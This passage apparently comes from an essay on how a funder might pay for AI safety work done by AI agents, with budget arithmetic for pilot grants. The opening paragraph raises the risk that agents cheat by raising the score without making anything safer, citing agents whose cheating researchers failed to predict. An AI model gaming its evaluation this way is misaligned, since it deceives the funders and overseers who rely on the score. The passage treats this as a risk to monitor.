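Agents might also learn to raise the score without making anything safer. The author accepts this risk and says the funder should stop the program if it happens. The funder would have to notice the cheating in time, which is a good reason to pay a separate group to look for it. Wen and colleagues failed to predict how their agents would cheat even in an $18,000 run.

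Even $100 million would not buy as much agent labor as a developer uses. Spent entirely on agents at $4 an hour, it would buy 12,500 agent-years, or about 35 days of the agent time on Anthropic's main platform. It would come closer to covering the safety work alone, which would cost about $126 million a year at the same rate if 12% of the platform's agents worked on safety.

A funder with $30 million can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It could give each of its 60 groups $5,000 for a pilot, $300,000 in total, and hold the other $2.7 million of its cautious budget for groups that have a working test and people free to read the results. If ten groups qualified, each could receive $270,000, which would pay for more agents than the $50,000 each group would get from an equal split. Less of the money would also go to output that nobody has time to check.
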